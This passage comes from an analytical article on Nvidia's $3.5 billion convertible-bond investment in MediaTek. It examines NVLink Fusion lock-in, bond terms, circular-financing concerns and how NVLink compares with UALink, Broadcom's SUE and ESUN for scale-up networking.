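In *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek to extend its grip on AI*, Patrizio (2026) writes that the deal helps lock customers in because NVLink Fusion won't connect to AMD processors. That is true of AMD's accelerators, but an XPU should still be able to use an AMD CPU as its host over PCIe.

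Dependence on Nvidia also affects the customer's schedule. A company that starts a design in early 2027 around the sixth-generation chiplet might receive its accelerators in 2029. By then Nvidia plans to be selling Feynman systems with a newer NVLink. The company would need Nvidia to keep making sixth-generation switches for as long as it buys the accelerators, and to supply spares for perhaps five years after that. Nvidia has not said publicly whether its newer switches will accept an older chiplet. If the company designs for the newer generation instead, any delay at Nvidia would also delay its accelerators.

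Nvidia can also change the product while customers are still designing chips for it. When it lowered Vera Rubin's NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3.0 terabytes per second, its own GPUs lost a sixth of their network speed, so the change did not favor them. But a company that had designed an XPU around the higher figure could not have bought the missing bandwidth from anyone else.

### Terms that are not public

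Nvidia and MediaTek have not announced prices for the chiplet or switches, license terms, or who would get parts first in a shortage. Customers presumably negotiate these terms privately, and should do so before tape-out, while they can still threaten to use another network.

Suppose Nvidia's parts cost $3,000 per accelerator, as in the earlier example, and Nvidia raises the price by 20% for the second year. The increase would total $60 million on 100,000 accelerators. The customer would probably pay it, because avoiding it would require a new package and perhaps a new compute die, which could cost as much and leave the customer without new chips for about a year. A contract that fixes prices and minimum quantities in advance removes most of this risk, but a start-up has much less bargaining power than Amazon, which buys Nvidia's GPUs by the million.

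### How far Nvidia's replies go

Nvidia responds to the charge of lock-in by saying that UCIe and MGX are open, that many companies supply the parts, and that customers can take as few of the optional parts as they like. Each point is true of some part of the system. A customer unhappy with one maker of MGX racks can switch to another. It can also leave MediaTek for Marvell, Alchip or GUC and stay on NVLink, so the platform may well make customers less dependent on any one design house.

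None of this provides a second source for the chiplet or the switches. UCIe makes it easier for the customer to drop NVLink from its next chip, but doesn't help with chips already in racks.

Whether NVLink Fusion increases a customer's reliance on Nvidia depends on what the customer would do otherwise. A company that now buys only GPUs, as a model developer might, would rely less on Nvidia if it built its own XPU on NVLink, because it would choose its own compute design and buy fewer of Nvidia's parts. A company that already has its own accelerator and network, as a cloud company might, would rely on Nvidia more if it adopted NVLink Fusion.

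### Why Nvidia helps chips that compete with its GPUs

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek* describes NVLink Fusion as a hedge. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all developing accelerators, partly to spend less on GPUs. Nvidia can't necessarily stop them, but it can still try to sell them the network, the CPUs and the racks.

Counterpoint Research argues that the compute die is the only part hyperscalers insist on owning. Nvidia can therefore sell the network, rack, system design, software and memory design for a custom accelerator it didn't build. MediaTek takes this offer to customers Nvidia doesn't serve directly. In Counterpoint's view, Nvidia is now selling the same kind of custom-chip engagement that Broadcom and Marvell built their accelerator businesses on.

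Some assumed prices show when this strategy pays. Say an operator spends $40,000 for each GPU in a rack, of which $30,000 is for the GPU and its memory and $10,000 for Nvidia's network, CPU and other parts. If the operator builds an XPU on a rival network, Nvidia gets nothing. If the XPU uses NVLink Fusion, Nvidia gets $10,000. But if the operator would have bought a GPU and builds an XPU only because NVLink Fusion makes it easy, Nvidia loses $30,000. Let p be the share of XPUs that exist only because of the platform. Nvidia comes out ahead in revenue when:

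10,000 × (1 − p) > 30,000 × p

This condition holds when p is below 25%. For Amazon, which was building Trainium chips long before NVLink Fusion, p is close to zero. It is probably higher for model developers ordering their first accelerator, who are among the customers MediaTek names in its announcement. Nvidia must think that most of these developers would leave GPUs anyway or will keep buying them alongside their own chips.

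The same prices give customers a reason to worry about supply. A 72-accelerator rack would bring Nvidia $2.9 million with GPUs and $720,000 with XPUs, and both need the same number of switches. If switches ran short, Nvidia would have an obvious reason to fill its GPU racks first. It would also have a reason not to, because if it left XPU customers without parts, it would soon have trouble finding new customers for the platform.

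### Broadcom without Nvidia

Broadcom is the largest company missing from this arrangement. Counterpoint thinks the MediaTek deal both hurts and helps Broadcom. Nvidia is now competing for Broadcom's kind of business, and Broadcom has nothing comparable to NVHBM's base die. But now that Marvell and MediaTek both offer NVLink Fusion, Broadcom is the only choice for a company that wants a big design house without "NVIDIA attached".

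That could matter to a company that wants its own chip to avoid depending on Nvidia. It might not want to show its plans to a design house that Nvidia helps finance, even though a bondholder has no right to see a customer's designs. Broadcom can also cite large projects of its own. OpenAI developed its Jalapeño accelerator with Broadcom, according to Techzine's *Nvidia invests $3.5 billion in MediaTek for custom AI chip support*.

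MediaTek and Marvell are not tied exclusively to Nvidia. MediaTek's biggest accelerator program appears to be Google's, which doesn't use NVLink, and Marvell also works for Google. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s First Investment in a Taiwan-Listed Firm in Spotlight* (2026) reports that Marvell disclosed a custom-chip agreement with Google in August 2026, five months after Nvidia invested $2 billion in Marvell. Broadcom has its own interest in which network its customers choose, because it makes Ethernet switches and promotes its own method of using them for scale-up. A customer that hires Broadcom to avoid relying on Nvidia for networking may therefore end up relying on Broadcom.

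### The bond purchase

Nvidia invested in MediaTek through convertible bonds. A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. If the share price rises well above that level, the lender converts and owns shares worth more than the loan. Otherwise, the lender keeps the bond and is repaid when it matures, provided the borrower can pay.

A month earlier, on 31 July, MediaTek's board had approved what the company called a "discretionary US$5 billion financing budget" to secure supplies and to expand from AI chips into complete systems. MediaTek raised $3.9 billion by issuing bonds. Focus Taiwan (2026), the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, reports that this was the largest such offering ever by a Taiwanese company, and that Nvidia, Alphabet and international institutions took part.

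| Term | Convertible bonds of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Total | $3.9 billion |
| Nvidia's share | $3.5 billion, or 17,500 bonds of $200,000 |
| Alphabet's share | Not disclosed |
| Interest | None |
| Issue and maturity | 8 September 2026 to 8 September 2031 |
| Conversion price | NT$4,513.75 per share |
| Earliest conversion | Three months after issue |

According to 林 (2026), in *輝達砸千億認購海外可轉債！聯發科開盤股價一字鎖漲停*, MediaTek's stock exchange filing gave the total and the conversion price. The conversion price is 15% above the 31 August closing share price of NT$3,925. Rooprai, writing for Reuters, confirms that Nvidia's investment is $3.5 billion. The number of bonds and the interest rate come from TrendForce's summary of a Taiwanese newspaper report. The dates come from 황 (2026), in *엔비디아-미디어텍 35억달러 동맹 ② '신의 한 수' 두 배 랠리 예고*, and mean that Nvidia could not convert any of its bonds before 8 December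 2026.

The possible stake is small. MediaTek had about 1,605 million shares, by the count in KGI's *雙贏合作* (2026), a broker's note that also implies an exchange rate of about NT$31.7 to the dollar. TWSE (2026), the Taiwan Stock Exchange, lists capital of NT$16.04 billion, which gives nearly the same number of shares at the usual face value of NT$10. At that exchange rate:

- Nvidia's bonds convert into $3.5 billion × 31.7 / 4,513.75 ≈ 24.6 million shares.
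- All the bonds together convert into about 27.4 million shares.
- Nvidia's stake after full conversion is 24.6 / (1,605 + 27.4) ≈ 1.5%.

The contract may fix a slightly different exchange rate, but at NT$32 Nvidia's stake after conversion would still be 1.5%. All the bondholders together would own about 1.7%, which matches the maximum dilution that TrendForce and KGI report. A 1.5% stake wouldn't give Nvidia control of MediaTek, and bondholders normally have no vote until they convert.

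The bond could be a good investment for Nvidia. On 1 September, MediaTek's shares rose by the daily limit to NT$4,315, about 5% below the conversion price. If they reached KGI's target of NT$6,600, the shares Nvidia would receive on conversion would be worth about $5.1 billion. Nvidia's main cost is the interest it forgoes by lending $3.5 billion interest-free, which at an assumed 4% is $140 million a year. MediaTek saves the same amount.

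### Alphabet's part and the worry about circular financing

Nvidia bought all but $400 million of the offering, and Alphabet and the institutional investors bought the rest. Alphabet's portion could therefore convert into at most about 0.2% of MediaTek. A Google senior vice president described the purchase as a chance to invest in an excellent company, according to 台灣大紀元's *認購聯發科可轉債 Google副總裁：投資優秀公司機會*. If analysts are right that Google is MediaTek's main accelerator customer, Google also benefits if MediaTek has enough cash to buy parts.

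Nvidia's money may help pay for Google's TPUs. KGI expects MediaTek to spend the proceeds mainly on securing supplies, especially package substrates, for the TPU volumes it forecasts for 2027 to 2029. Nvidia would be financing a competitor to its GPUs, though it would also benefit from the profit through MediaTek's share price. For this reason, KGI thinks the deal could earn Nvidia a high return even as a purely financial investment.

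Rooprai notes that the purchase could add to investors' concerns about circular financing, in which a supplier gives money to companies that then buy its products. The supplier's sales look healthy, but its own cash funds part of the demand. There is less reason for concern here than with a start-up that couldn't otherwise afford Nvidia's products, because MediaTek is profitable and, by KGI's figures, had about NT$248 billion ($7.8 billion) in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025. Demand for NVLink Fusion chips will also have to come from MediaTek's customers, who pay for them. The concern grows if Nvidia invests in those customers too, as it reportedly plans to do with d-Matrix.

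### Whether the bonds bind MediaTek

Patrizio writes that MediaTek will adopt NVLink Fusion "in return" for the investment. IEEE ComSoc goes further, concluding that the bonds and the NVLink Fusion license "effectively bind" MediaTek to Nvidia, but it cites no term that would bind it. The published terms don't mention NVLink, set a sales target or stop MediaTek from offering another network. The companies announced the bonds and the platform together, so they could have signed a separate agreement with such conditions.

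A deal between Google and Marvell explicitly ties equity to chip revenue. TrendForce reports that it includes warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for up to 58.97 million Marvell shares. Most of the warrants take effect in 240 steps, one for each $500 million of revenue Marvell earns from custom products, up to $120 billion. By contrast, Nvidia's disclosed rights under the MediaTek bonds do not depend on how many NVLink Fusion chips MediaTek sells.

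MediaTek also has its own reasons to avoid an exclusive commitment. It already had an NVLink Fusion offer in May 2025, long before the bonds. In a UALink or Ethernet design it can sell its own SerDes, which would probably earn it more than passing on Nvidia's chiplet. Techzine describes NVLink Fusion as something MediaTek's customers "can now opt for", and it is probably best to treat it as optional until a contract shows otherwise. MediaTek may still recommend Nvidia's platform more strongly than it would have without the investment, so a customer should ask it to price an alternative too.

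### UALink and Ethernet for scale-up

UALink, the open standard for scale-up networks, has AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its backers. The first specification, from April 2025, sets each lane at 200 gigabits per second in each direction, groups up to four lanes into a port, and allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one domain. An accelerator's total UALink bandwidth depends on how many ports its designer includes. An XPU would need 60 lanes, or 15 full ports, to match the current Vera Rubin specification of 1.5 terabytes per second in each direction.

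Ethernet-based designs start from a network that every data center already uses, but ordinary Ethernet has two weaknesses inside a rack. Congested switches drop packets, which the sender must detect and resend, and short messages waste much of the link's bandwidth. For example, a 128-byte write with normal Ethernet and internet headers takes about 194 bytes on the wire, so overhead uses a third of the bandwidth.

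Broadcom's Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE) addresses both. A sender transmits only when the next device has room, and the two ends of a link resend damaged data between themselves. SUE also packs several messages for the same destination into one frame. With normal headers, eight 128-byte writes in one frame use about 94% of the link, not counting the address each write needs, and shorter headers save a little more.

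ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking) is a broader effort that the Open Compute Project began in October 2025. Its members want switches and accelerators from different companies to handle headers, errors and lossless delivery in the same way. ESUN does not cover the accelerator's own messages, so a customer still has to choose or design those. The founding members included Broadcom, AMD, Marvell and Nvidia, which sells Ethernet switches as well as NVLink.

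The table compares NVLink with the 2025 versions of these designs. UALink has since reached version 2.0, and the others may have newer versions too, so a customer should treat the alternatives' figures as minimums.

| | Bandwidth | Accelerators in one domain | Access to another accelerator's memory | Source of switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, sixth generation | 3.0 to 3.6 terabytes per second per accelerator, both directions | 72 | Reads, writes, atomic operations | Nvidia only |
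| UALink 1.0 | 200 gigabits per second per lane, each way | Up to 1,024 | Reads, writes, atomic operations | Open to any maker |
| SUE | 100 or 200 gigabits per second per lane, each way | Up to 512 with one layer of Broadcom's largest switches | Carries the commands the XPU's designer chooses | Mainly Broadcom |
| ESUN | Set by the Ethernet links | Set by the switches | Left to the XPU's designer | Open to any maker |

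The domain sizes are hard to compare directly. NVLink's 72 is the number of accelerators in a rack that Nvidia sells, while 1,024 is the number that the UALink specification can address. To build a working 1,024-accelerator machine, someone still has to design the cables and racks and find the faults.

Switches are the more urgent problem. In June 2025, Broadcom announced the first shipments of Tomahawk 6, an Ethernet switch chip with 512 ports of 200 gigabits per second. A month later, it announced the first shipments of Tomahawk Ultra, a lower-latency chip. A 72-accelerator rack with 1.5 terabytes per second each way per accelerator would need nine Tomahawk 6 chips, if each accelerator ran up to seven lanes to every switch. The switch chips are therefore available, but the customer would also need a rack to hold them.

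UALink switches were further behind. Patel and colleagues' account of Trainium3, in which UALink switches come last, suggests that none was ready in volume in December 2025. AMD's design for Helios, the 72-GPU rack it planned for 2026, sends UALink messages through Ethernet switches. A MediaTek customer that prefers a pure UALink design should ask for a working switch to test and a firm delivery date before it finalizes the package.

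### Whether the rivals lack NVLink's memory features

The designs of UALink and SUE cast doubt on IEEE ComSoc's claim that both lack the memory coherence and direct connections between accelerators that NVLink has.

Traffic between accelerators in an NVLink rack passes through switches, as it does with UALink and SUE. If "direct" means that one accelerator can read or write another's memory without using ordinary network software, UALink's first specification provides that, along with atomic operations. SUE can also carry such commands, but the XPU's designer has to define them and build the circuits that execute them.

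ComSoc is right that UALink leaves coherence to software. But Nvidia has publicly promised coherence only over NVLink-C2C, not across the rack, and ComSoc seems to have applied that promise to the whole NVLink domain. A customer that needs coherence among 72 XPUs should get a written answer from Nvidia.

Most AI work would lose little without coherence. During text generation the model's parameters don't change, so an old copy is still correct. The partial results that accelerators exchange do change, but the software schedules the exchange and already tracks when each one is ready. Coherence would help more with irregular programs, such as a search through a shared graph that many processors update at once.

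NVLink's advantages over the open designs include switches that add up partial results as data passes through them, a communication library that already supports this, and Nvidia's years of experience with full racks. Tomahawk Ultra can do similar sums, but UALink's first specification left them for a later one. Latency is harder to compare because Broadcom gives 250 nanoseconds for a trip through Tomahawk Ultra, while Nvidia has published no comparable figure for its NVLink switch.

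### A network of the customer's own

A customer can also design its own network, as Google has, and have MediaTek supply the SerDes and cables. This gives the customer full control over features and timing, but it has to write all the communication software and find every fault itself. This approach therefore makes sense mainly for a company that will build several generations in large numbers.

A small domain is much easier to connect because it doesn't need a switch. Suppose a company's recommendation model fits on eight accelerators, each with 56 lanes of 200 gigabits per second. Eight lanes could run directly from each accelerator to each of its seven neighbors. That gives every pair 200 gigabytes per second each way and every accelerator a total of 1.4 terabytes per second, close to the current Vera Rubin figure. If the model outgrows eight chips, however, the company can't simply add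 a ninth, because all the lanes are already in use.
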